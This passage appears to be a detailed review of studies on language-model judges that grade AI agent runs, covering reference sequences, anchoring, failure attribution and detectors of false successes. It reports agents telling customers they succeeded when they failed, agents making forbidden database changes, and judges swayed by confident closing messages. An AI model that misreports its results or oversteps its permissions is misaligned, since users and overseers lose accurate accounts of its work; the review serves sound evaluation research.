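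Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered made almost no difference. It normally writes out its reasoning, but Verma and colleagues also ran it with reasoning switched off on the plans of the four open-weight models. Across 24 comparisons, its alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points, so its strong results with the reference don't seem to depend on extended reasoning. This may not apply to other kinds of judging, because these judges only had to check the outline of a short plan and could not look at any results, which left them little to work out.

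Changing the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, moved alignment by at most 0.6 points.

A panel of all six judges did about as well as the best single judge on hard tasks, scoring 82.5% with the reference and 79.5% without it. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges make the same mistakes. Without a reference, this has to be true to some extent, because when all the judges give full marks to the same plan, combining their scores can't correct a mistake.

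The study's recommendation of GPT-OSS-20B for systems that need a simple pass or fail seems to rest on an artefact of how scores were converted. The study recommends this judge because its alignment rises from 84.0% to 97.0% when its scores become pass-or-fail verdicts. But the conversion turns each 0.5 into whichever verdict the scorer gave, so a half mark always counts as correct, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. GPT-OSS-20B gave half marks 26.5% of the time, more than every other judge except GPT-5.4. A real system would have no scorer's verdict to copy, so its designers would have to decide whether a half mark means pass or fail.

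### The check against a person

The study's only evidence on whether the scorer is right comes from one annotator, who reviewed 120 hard plans, 20 from each dependency pattern. In each group of 20, the scorer had taken marks off 14 plans and given full marks to 6. Because this sample may contain more imperfect plans than a random one would, the overall agreement of 92.7% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark.

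The annotator had also seen the scorer's scores, which probably encouraged agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw labels suggested by a language model shifted their own labels towards them. Those tasks were subjective, and the effect may be smaller for something as concrete as a list of calls. Having two people grade the plans without seeing the scores would be safer, and would also show how often careful people disagree.

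The comparison of the judges with this annotator has a larger problem. Replacing the 35 rejected scores could change a judge's average by at most 35/480, or 7.3 points, but the published drops are 10.2 points for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, 8.6 for QwQ-32B and 7.5 for GPT-5.4.

The true limit is lower still, because in about 16 of the 35 cases the scorer had taken off marks for extra arguments that the annotator considered valid. The scorer gives such a call 0.5 instead of 1, so correcting it can change the plan's score by at most 0.5. With 16 changes of up to 0.5 and 19 of up to 1, a judge's average could move by at most 5.6 points, which is less than the average drop of 6.9 points across the six judges.

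These corrections should also have improved a generous judge's alignment. If a judge had already given full marks for the arguments, raising the human score from 0.5 to 1 would bring it closer to the judge's. Verma and colleagues attribute the drops to people being more lenient than either the scorer or the judges. That could explain some loss of alignment, but not a loss larger than the arithmetic allows.

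It isn't clear what went wrong. The paper once calls the 35 disagreements "records", though they are individual scores. If all four scores on each affected plan were replaced, the drops could be larger. The annotator was asked only to agree or disagree and give a brief reason, so someone must have turned each disagreement into a number. The text also misstates two rankings. It ranks QwQ-32B fourth in alignment with the human, but the paper's figures put that model third. It also says that GPT-OSS-120B comes first against both the scorer and the human, but QwQ-32B is slightly ahead against the scorer.

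Until someone explains the discrepancy, the recommendation to use GPT-OSS-120B for agreement with people has little support. The 92.7% agreement between the annotator and the scorer doesn't depend on this calculation, so the discrepancy doesn't affect it. A better test would take little extra work, because the judges have already graded these 120 plans without the reference. Comparing both sets of verdicts with independent human scores would show whether the reference made any judge more accurate, which alignment with the scorer can't show.

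### What a plan and its reference leave out

The agents in this study never see what a tool returns, so their judges lack the evidence that a full run contains. The reference may therefore help these judges more than it would help judges that see a full run.

On the other hand, both prompts instruct the judge not to check argument values, and the scorer ignores them too, so the reference can't help by exposing an error such as a wrong date. The reference could improve the judging of complete runs by more or less than it did in this study.

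The agents' own scores suggest that the scorer's comparison with the reference can be a poor measure of correctness. On easy tasks, the scorer gives GPT-5.4 an average of 82.0%, compared with 83.5% for SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 89.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4 may have made more unnecessary calls, and SmolLM3-3B may have scored higher because its unreadable plans were left out. But GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be worse than these models at planning three or four tool calls. More likely, it often found a different way to do the task and lost marks for differing from the reference.

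## Why a reference can make a judge less accurate

Verma and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses of Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.4 to anchoring, which means relying on the reference instead of checking the run itself. An anchored judge can fail a correct run or pass a faulty one. For example, if the customer has already named her fare, the agent can read the fare rules before it reads the booking, but the judge might fail it because the reference lists those calls in the opposite order. The judge might also pass an agent that skips the fare check if the reference mistakenly omits it.

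A fall in accuracy isn't enough to show anchoring, because any change to a prompt can change the verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) separates the effect of mentioning an earlier score from the effect of that score's value. GPT-4.1 graded one summary 100 times with no earlier score in the prompt, then 100 times with each of four earlier scores, from 1.0 to 3.9. A change in the average grade when a score is mentioned would show the first effect, and new grades that rise with the earlier scores would show the second. A test of references likewise needs to compare a reference with none, and a correct reference with a wrong one.

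### References from the wrong task

Verma and colleagues had Gemini and QwQ-32B judge Llama-3.3-70B's plans with a correct reference, a wrong reference and no reference. The wrong reference listed the expected calls from a random task with the same dependency pattern. They report that Gemini did equally well with the correct and the wrong reference, while QwQ did as well with the wrong reference as with none. They conclude that Gemini anchors to a reference regardless of what it contains.

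However, the paper has two sets of figures for the correct reference, both covering the same judges, agent model and difficulty levels. The table shows alignment in percent.

| Judge and difficulty | No reference | Correct reference, main results | Correct reference, swap test | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, easy | 95.7 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemini, medium | 92.2 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
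| Gemini, hard | 84.6 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| QwQ, easy | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| QwQ, medium | 92.1 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| QwQ, hard | 84.4 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

On hard tasks, the two figures for the correct reference differ by about 3 points for both judges. Chance can't explain this, since the 95% confidence interval around Gemini's 82.2% is 81.6% to 82.7%. In the swap test, the hard-task figures for the correct and wrong references are identical for both judges, so someone may have copied one column into the other. Copying wouldn't explain QwQ's medium-task figure, which is also too low. The paper's appendix on the test only repeats the conclusions and cites the same table, so it doesn't resolve these discrepancies. The main results seem more reliable, because they match the paper's separate table of confidence intervals.

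With either set of figures, Gemini does worse with any reference than with none at every level of difficulty, and QwQ does about as well with a wrong reference as with none. The claim that Gemini does equally well with correct and wrong references is true only on medium tasks, according to the main results. On easy tasks, Gemini did 2.0 points better with the wrong reference than with the correct one, and on hard tasks it did 3.3 points worse. These differences mostly cancel out, so on average Gemini did 4.4 points worse with a correct reference than with none, and 4.9 points worse with a wrong one.

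The interpretation of QwQ's results depends more on which figures are used. In the main results, the correct reference adds 3.1 points on hard tasks and the wrong one adds 0.2, which suggests that QwQ uses a good reference and ignores an irrelevant one. In the swap test's own figures, the correct reference also adds only 0.2 points, so there was almost no gain for the swap to remove.

Verma and colleagues call Gemini's result "pure anchoring", but Gemini can't have relied much on the wrong reference list. A judge that graded these plans against a list from another task would find almost none of the expected tools and give scores near 0, so its alignment would be about 4% on easy tasks and 16% on hard ones. Gemini's alignment was 92.5% and 78.9%. Its verdicts changed because it had a list at all, or because of the wording that came with the list.

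The prompt's wording is a plausible cause. The with-reference prompt puts the expected calls at the very end and doesn't explain how to use them, except to forbid comparing their argument values with those in the plan. Its test for tool choice is also stricter than the other prompt's, which could lower a judge's scores whatever the list contains. Running the with-reference prompt with an empty list would show how much of Gemini's loss comes from the wording, but the paper reports no such test. The paper also leaves GPT-5.4 out of the swap test, so there is even less evidence that GPT-5.4 anchors.

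### Too strict or too generous?

According to the paper's main text, the judges that lost accuracy mark down plans that take the steps in a different but equally good order. Such anchoring would raise their alignment with the scorer, however, because the scorer also marks those plans down, as it did with the swapped calls in the purchase example.

If the scorer gives $p$, then giving a half mark instead of full marks changes a judge's alignment by

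$$\big(1-|0.5-p|\big)-p$$

This is negative only when $p$ is above 0.75. Giving 0 instead of full marks lowers alignment only when $p$ is above 0.5. Strictness therefore lowers a judge's alignment only on plans that the scorer rates fairly highly.

Excessive generosity can't explain much of Gemini's loss of alignment either. Its alignment on the order of calls fell from 80.4% without the reference to 64.2% with it. Judges without a reference give full marks on about nine scores in ten, so Gemini had little room to give more. If the remaining tenth were all half marks and Gemini had raised every one, its alignment would have fallen by at most 5 points. This estimate is rough because the nine in ten is an average over all judges and criteria, but it suggests that Gemini mostly gave lower marks for order to plans that the scorer rated highly.

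A reference could make a judge less accurate, for example, when a plan contains extra calls. The order formula ignores everything after the last position in the reference, so a plan that follows the reference and then adds a call scores 1. A judge comparing the two lists might take off half a mark for the extra call. Verma and colleagues have released all the verdicts, so readers should be able to check whether this happens.

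In the paper's three case studies, Gemini instead gives too much credit when it has the reference. This follows from how the cases were chosen, which was by searching Gemini's verdicts on hard tasks for scores that were above the scorer's with the reference but no more than 0.1 above it without the reference. The search found 1,322 records. It can't find cases where Gemini is too strict with the reference, and the paper doesn't count the cases that go the other way.

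In one case, a user has cheese that stood at 20°C for 6.5 hours and wants to know how fast the bacteria are growing, what temperature would keep the cheese safe for 120 hours, and its shelf life at that temperature. The plan leaves out the shelf-life call, so the scorer gives the plan 0.67 for order. With the reference, Gemini gives full marks because the growth rate comes before the temperature. Without the reference, Gemini gives a half mark, but it objects to a repeated call and doesn't mention the missing one. Full marks seem fair for the order of the calls in the plan, since the missing call is a problem of coverage.

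The case about a cloud computing bill is better evidence. A user has spent $4,800 in 15 days and asks whether the bill will exceed an $8,000 budget. The plan's first call needs a predicted trend that no earlier call produces. Gemini flags this defect when it judges without the reference, but with the reference it treats the two calls as independent and gives full marks. The reference may have caused Gemini to miss a real defect. However, the paper seems to describe a two-call reference but reports an order score of 0.33, although such a reference allows only 0, 0.5 or 1.

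The power grid case, where the agent uses both expected tools and one more, may even count in favour of the reference. Gemini gave coverage full marks with the reference but a half mark without it, on the grounds that the agent should have used another tool to sum up the results. The paper treats full marks as the error, but its own coverage formula also gives full marks. If the formula is right, the reference corrected a mistake, and the case shouldn't have met the search criteria.

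Verma and colleagues also write that Gemini's reasons in these cases refer explicitly to the reference, but none of the three printed reasons mentions it. Gemini's output is somewhat random, so two verdicts on the same plan could differ by chance. Of the three cases, only the cloud bill case looks like anchoring, and it would be more convincing if several repeated runs gave the same result.

### Wrong references for the right question

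A judge can easily recognise a reference from another task as irrelevant. A sharper test would use a reference that fits the task but contains a mistake, such as a sequence for the flight change that omits the fare check. If a judge failed the run that skips the check when judging without a reference, but passed the same run when given the flawed reference, that would be clear evidence of anchoring. Researchers have run tests like this on judges of text.

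*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five models mark answers to school exam and textbook questions. Giving the models the official solution reduced the average marking error for all five, from 12.0% to 6.5% of the available marks for Claude and from 11.2% to 10.1% for Grok. But when the models were given deliberately false solutions, they gave some correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the false ones.

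*Cliff* (2026) found the same pattern in a judge that looks for the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. A correct reference solution made the judge more accurate and helped it locate the mistake more precisely, while an incorrect one made it worse at both. *Cliff* therefore uses a reference only after an automatic check confirms that it is correct. With these references, the judge was right over 90% of the time, and its location for the mistake was off by about three sentences on average.

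Judges can also err in the other direction and ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with false ones. They then asked 13 judges to grade one answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false one. A judge counted as correct if it followed whichever reference it had. These are the results on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

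| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |

With a false reference, a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score 0%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, so it followed the false reference at most about half the time. Judges often rejected answers even when they matched the false reference, and accuracy dropped most on those answers.

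Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure because they define a correct answer as one that matches the reference. That definition makes sense when facts have changed since the judge was trained. But if the reference may be wrong, a judge that doesn't always follow it offers some protection against its errors. Following the reference conflicts with guarding against its errors, so a user has to decide whether to trust the reference or the judge more.

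A judge's confidence in its own answer seems to affect whether it follows the reference. Judges resisted false references most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference. Judges were about as accurate with the true reference as they were when their own answer replaced it, so disagreeing with a correct reference didn't by itself stop them from using it. They may have been unsure of the answers they got wrong.

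This may explain why the physics judges followed false solutions while many of the factual judges didn't. A model can recall who won a race more easily than work out a physics problem. It is even less likely to recall the right sequence of calls for an airline's tools, so I expect a plausible but incorrect reference to mislead judges of agent runs too.

### When a reference helps

Judges of text gain most from a reference when few answers are acceptable. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers to each of 1,331 legal questions. They ran five of the judges with and without a reference answer, and all five did better with it, by 2.8 to 8.3 points overall. The gain depended heavily on the type of task:

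| Type of task | Average gain for the five judges, in points |
|---|---|
| Decisions, such as predicting a sentence | +9.4 |
| Understanding, such as extracting a timeline | +7.8 |
| Knowledge, such as reciting a statute | +7.1 |
| Analysis, such as identifying the disputed issue | +2.4 |
| Writing, such as drafting an indictment | +0.6 |

On the writing tasks, GPT-4o lost 3.2 points and Kimi-K2.5 lost 5.2. With only 124 writing pairs, these losses come from a handful of verdicts, but they fit the pattern. Lawyers can draft a good indictment in many ways, and an LLM judge may prefer a draft that resembles the reference. The gains on the other tasks may be somewhat overstated, because the annotators used the reference answers to write the criteria used for the labels.

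A reference can still help with open-ended work by making a judge less generous. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, needed scores to train agents that write research reports. When a judge graded each report alone, about half the scores were close to the maximum. They then had the judge decide whether each report was better than, equal to or worse than a reference report from a stronger model. It chose "worse" nearly every time, so the scores were just as useless for training. What worked was to have the judge score both reports in detail and calculate

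$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{agent}}}{J_{\text{agent}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $J$ is a weighted total between 0 and 1. An agent's report with 0.6 against a reference with 0.8 gets 0.43, and a better report would get more even if it still lost. Xie and colleagues were looking for scores that vary, though, and didn't report whether the scores became more accurate.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares its judge's marks with correct ones. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the judge overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof looked sophisticated but had a fundamental logical error.

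A reference also helps more when the judge is weak at the task. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers, with and without references written by GPT-4o, on five datasets with human verdicts. The references raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell slightly.

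How much a reference helps probably depends on how much better it is than anything the judge could produce. GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points from its own references. On a harder dataset, its accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.8% with its own references and to 88.4% after people had corrected some of them. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge in the legal study, still gained 5.0 points, since the reference answers may have contained details it didn't know. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a further risk when a judge writes its own reference. If the judge is confident in a wrong answer, it will penalise correct answers for being different.

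The judge's instructions also make a large difference. Shi and colleagues compared two existing pairs of prompts with their own, which tells the judge to treat the reference as an example of a successful answer and check facts against it.

| Prompts | Without a reference | With a reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% | +1.7 |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | +2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% | +5.4 |

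With another of their prompts, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference. This worked well for the 11 open models, which reached 77.7% accuracy. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%, while the prompt in the table raised it to 87.6%. The references were the same, so the difference came from the instruction to look for similarity.

Even the more successful prompt would be risky for judging agent runs, because it discourages content that goes beyond the reference. A judge following it might fail an agent that also reads the rules for flexible fares. Similarly, *Rubricon* (2026) reports that grading criteria based on an expert's answer tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements, which risked penalising other valid answers. The prompt in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by explicitly allowing valid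 derivations that differ from the reference.

For the flight change, a good instruction would also tell the judge which part of the reference's order is required, namely that the fare check comes before the change. Verma and colleagues' prompt has no such instruction. Adding one and rerunning Gemini would show whether the loss of accuracy came from the reference itself or from the lack of guidance on how to use it.

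## Final answers, task specifications and policies as help for the judge

Many benchmarks include other information that a judge wouldn't normally see, such as the correct final answer, a specification of the task or the policy that the agent had to follow. A final answer or a policy doesn't prescribe a particular sequence of actions, so it gives a judge less to anchor to than a reference sequence does. But neither reliably makes judges more accurate, and in one experiment the policy made the strongest judge much worse.

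### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) test whether a judge can find that step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. In each run, a team of agents takes turns working on a question that may need web searches, files or code. The judge has to name the agent and the step that caused the failure.

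In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team for that particular question, and none of these runs has more than 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

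$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

The labels only approximate this definition. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Their instructions were to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, which isn't always the one that made the earliest decisive mistake. A judge can therefore disagree with a label for good reason.

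GPT-4o diagnosed the runs in three ways. It read the whole run at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the run that seemed to contain the mistake. Each method had a version with one extra line in the prompt that gave the correct answer to the question. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, combined the results for all 184 runs:

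| Method | Right agent, without answer | Right agent, with answer | Right step, without answer | Right step, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 51.9% | 54.6% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| One step at a time | 28.1% | 35.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Repeated halving | 32.0% | 46.5% | 13.5% | 18.6% |
| Random guess | 23.7% | 23.7% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Without the answer, all three methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. In Zhang and colleagues' results, which keep the two groups of runs apart, providing the answer improved nine scores, lowered two by only about one run each, and left one unchanged. They nevertheless write that the answer helped in every case and on every measure.

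The correct answer helped most when the judge saw only part of the run. A judge that reads one step at a time doesn't see how the run ends, and its prompt doesn't mention that the run failed. The correct answer gives it some idea of where the run should lead. A judge that reads the whole run at once already has the wrong final answer and the information that the run failed, so the correct answer adds much less.

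### Why the answer says little about the step

In ordinary grading, a correct answer is useful because it can settle whether the agent succeeded. Here the agent is already known to have failed, and the judge has to find where it went wrong. The correct answer helps less with that, because many different mistakes lead to the same wrong answer.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which agents had to count the lattice physics papers from January 2020 that were available in "ps" format. The opening message passes on a result of 0 from earlier work. An agent then writes a script that looks for the letters "ps" in each paper's web address, which doesn't indicate the format. The script returns 0 in the next step, and the last agent accepts this as the answer.

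A judge that knows the correct count can tell that 0 is wrong. But 0 appears in the opening message, the script's output and the final answer, while the flaw is in the script, which doesn't state any result. To find the flaw, the judge has to work out what the script searches. A reference sequence might help more, because it would contain a search that works.

The mistake can also come long before the first visible sign of trouble. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang) describes a run in which agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in early 2024. They wrongly answered "North" because in step 2 one of them had downloaded a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this appeared only in step 11. Knowing the right region wouldn't point a judge to the file.

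### Stronger judges with the answer

*AgenTracer* tested eight more models on Who&When, all reading the whole run at once. The table shows how many of the eight did better or worse when given the answer.

| What the judge had to name | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, assembled teams (126 runs) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Step, assembled teams (126 runs) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent, Magentic-One (58 runs) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
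| Step, Magentic-One (58 runs) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The paper concludes that the answer "may sometimes mislead the attribution process". It cites Who&When for the same finding, but Who&When reported the opposite. The paper's clearest example is Qwen3-Coder, which named the right agent in 60.4% of the Magentic-One runs without the answer and 51.7% with it, a difference of five runs. Llama-3.2-3B named the right agent in seven fewer runs with the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 in four more. With so few runs, changes of this size in both directions are weak evidence that the answer misleads the judge.

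One caption in the paper calls the extra information a ground-truth trajectory, which would make it a reference sequence. The caption is probably wrong, because the method section describes a solution to the question and Who&When's own prompts supply only the final answer.

The changes are larger on the paper's own dataset. On its 63 failed mathematics runs, giving the judge the answer raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in naming the step that caused the failure from 18.5% to 29.5% and cut Qwen3-Coder's from 22.2% to 11.1%. DeepSeek-R1 may have had an unfair advantage, because judging with the answer put it in much the same position as when it helped label the runs that had failed naturally. For those labels, it proposed a correction for each step with the solution in its prompt, and the label was the first step whose correction led to success.

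Bakish and colleagues tested newer models. In their method, one model turns the failed run into a graph, with links wherever a later step reused an earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure. A second stage follows the links backwards and checks them against the original record. They compare this with simpler methods and with CHIEF, an earlier method that also builds a graph. These are the results for naming the right step in the runs by assembled teams:

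| Method | Judge | Without answer | With answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 44.0% |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| Influence graph | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 51.6% |
| Influence graph | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Influence graph | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 52.0% |

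Bakish and colleagues say that the answer doesn't consistently help, and that their own method never lost more than four runs when given it, which is within sampling noise. That limit holds for naming the step, but Opus 5 lost five of 125 runs when naming the agent. All four models did slightly worse with the answer. They judged the same runs, so their results aren't independent, but they make it unlikely that the answer really helps this method.

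The layout of the run mattered far more than the answer. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding information, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 19.8% to 45.2% and Sonnet 4's from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already follow the ungrouped record. Sonnet's gain may be inflated, since *AgenTracer* measured 38.8% for the same model on the same runs without grouping. Even from that baseline, the gain would be about 10 points, which is larger than almost any effect of the answer on these newer models.

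### Using the answer to score repeated runs

Ge and colleagues use known outcomes in a different way. They run the failed task 20 more times and look for actions that are common in the failures and rare in the successes. Suppose an action appears in $n_f$ failed runs and $n_s$ successful ones, and is missing from $m_f$ failed runs. Its basic score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_f}{n_f+m_f}+\frac{n_f}{n_f+n_s}\right)$$

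If 10 of the 21 runs fail, and a badly worded search appears in 8 of the failures and 2 of the successes, the search scores 0.80. A planning step that appears in all 21 runs scores 0.74. The full method also adjusts for how often an action is repeated and how active each agent is.

This method found the right action in 29.3% of the 184 runs. On the Magentic-One runs it reached 41.4%, while the influence graphs never exceeded 29.3%, but on the assembled teams it did much worse than the graphs, at 23.8%. It takes 105 minutes per failure on average and requires knowing which reruns succeeded. Checking the reruns against a correct answer can show this, and comparing outcomes across runs gives evidence about individual steps that the answer alone doesn't contain.

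### An answer key for customer-service runs

Advani's study covers the simpler question of whether the agent did the job. Of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, 616 (36%) were false successes, meaning the agent told the customer it had succeeded. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

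Five judges, using five prompts, had to separate about 95 false successes from about 105 real ones. The plain prompt shows the whole run and asks whether the agent completed the task. The others remove the agent's closing message, add a checklist, remove everything the agent wrote to the customer, or tell the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also graded the runs with the plain prompt plus the benchmark's task specification. The AUC did not exceed 0.65 under any of these conditions.

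| Judge | Plain prompt | No closing message | Plain prompt and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Advani compares the specification with the prompt without the closing message. Compared with the plain prompt, the specification raised Sonnet's AUC by 0.056. With about 200 runs, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so even this gain could be mostly chance.

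According to the paper's appendix, the specification contains the customer's scenario, the expected actions and the evaluation criteria. This was therefore a with-reference setting, although Advani doesn't describe it as one, and the judge had more than a reference sequence. The benchmark's code used much the same information to produce the pass and fail labels. A judge that carefully compared the run with the specification should have come close to those labels, but the best of the three reached only 0.632.

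The closing message is probably part of the reason. The agent usually says it has finished in both real and false successes, so the message is poor evidence, but judges seem to give it a lot of weight. Three judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent's closing language was confident than when it admitted failure. Removing the message raised the AUC for four of the five judges.

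For the three judges that also had the specification, removing one misleading message helped about as much as adding the whole answer key (average gains of 0.034 and 0.032). Advani didn't test the two changes together. That would be a good experiment, because a judge without the message would have to compare the expected actions with what the tools returned.

Advani also reports results on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. More information seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 a worse judge. Its AUC was 0.368 when it saw only the agent's calls and 0.289 when it also saw the task. The AUC fell again, to 0.274, when Advani added a note that an agent can't change anything by only reading data.

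However, the test can't establish this. All 200 runs had failed, with the agent declaring success in half and admitting failure in the other half. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed the task, so the correct verdict was always no. A perfect judge would have given every run the same score and received an AUC of 0.5. Sonnet's lower figures mean it was more confident about the failures the agents had admitted. They don't measure how often its verdicts were right.

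### What simple detectors learn from labels

The simple classifiers that beat the judges on τ²-bench are never given a specification. They learn from runs the benchmark has already labelled, so the answer key helps them during training. On tasks outside the training data, a classifier using single words and pairs of words from the closing message had an AUC of 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83.

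The classifiers learn patterns that are fairly specific to one kind of customer service. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, had an average AUC of about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.83.

Advani also compares how useful the classifier and the best judge would be to a team that can review only 10% of runs. The classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. About half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, compared with 58% of those the judge flagged, which suggests that the judge at least raised fewer false alarms.

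That last comparison is misleading. The published figures are consistent only if about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. If the judge were tested on runs with a 7% rate, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct. The judge is therefore much worse than the classifier on false alarms too.

The classifier's AUC of 0.95 on AppWorld measures how well it distinguishes agents that wrongly declare success from agents that admit failure. The data included no successful runs, so the figure doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell success from failure.

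### One fact from the reference

Im compares grading methods that differ in how much information they have. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels for task correctness, policy compliance and the decision to change the database or leave it alone. The figures come from the 120 labelled runs, weighted to represent all 2,160. The judge is GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | Information beyond the run | Task | Policy | Decision to change |
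|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scorer | Expected end state and required actions | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Write-expectation check | Whether the task calls for a change | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with policy | The policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge | None | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Always answer yes | None | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge did barely better than a rule that approves everything, because it passed about 92% of the runs that people considered incorrect. Giving the judge the policy lowered this to about 88%. Asking the judge twice wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its two verdicts on a run agreed 98.2% of the time. Im had shortened long runs, but that doesn't explain the errors, since giving the judge the full text of the 120 labelled runs changed its agreement with people by at most 2 points.

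The write-expectation check is the one-fact rule that caught all 11 forbidden changes. It passes a run if the run and the benchmark's reference sequence both change the database or both leave it alone. For the flight change, the reference contains a call to `change_flight`, so a run must change the database to pass. If the customer's fare had not allowed the change, the reference would contain only the two lookups, and the check would fail an agent that changed the flight anyway.

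Giving the program this one fact from the reference helped more than giving the judge the whole policy. The check agreed with people about the task 18 percentage points more often than the plain judge did, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was only about 5 points behind the benchmark's scorer, which had the full answer key.

The check caught every forbidden change, but Im's definition guaranteed that it would. A change counted as forbidden only if people judged the decision wrong and the reference contained no change, and the check tests the second condition.

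A better measure is that the check caught 24 of all 53 labelled runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. These were the 11 forbidden changes and 13 runs in which the agent didn't make a required change. In 25 of the 29 runs it missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but it made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The check also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the agent's decision was right.

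### When the policy made a strong judge worse

Im also tried two stronger models as judges on the 120 labelled runs, giving them the full text of each run. In this table, a run is fully correct if people approved it on all three counts.

| Judge | Policy in prompt? | Agreement on task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
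| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the best of the three, but not clearly better than the write-expectation check. With it, Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures.

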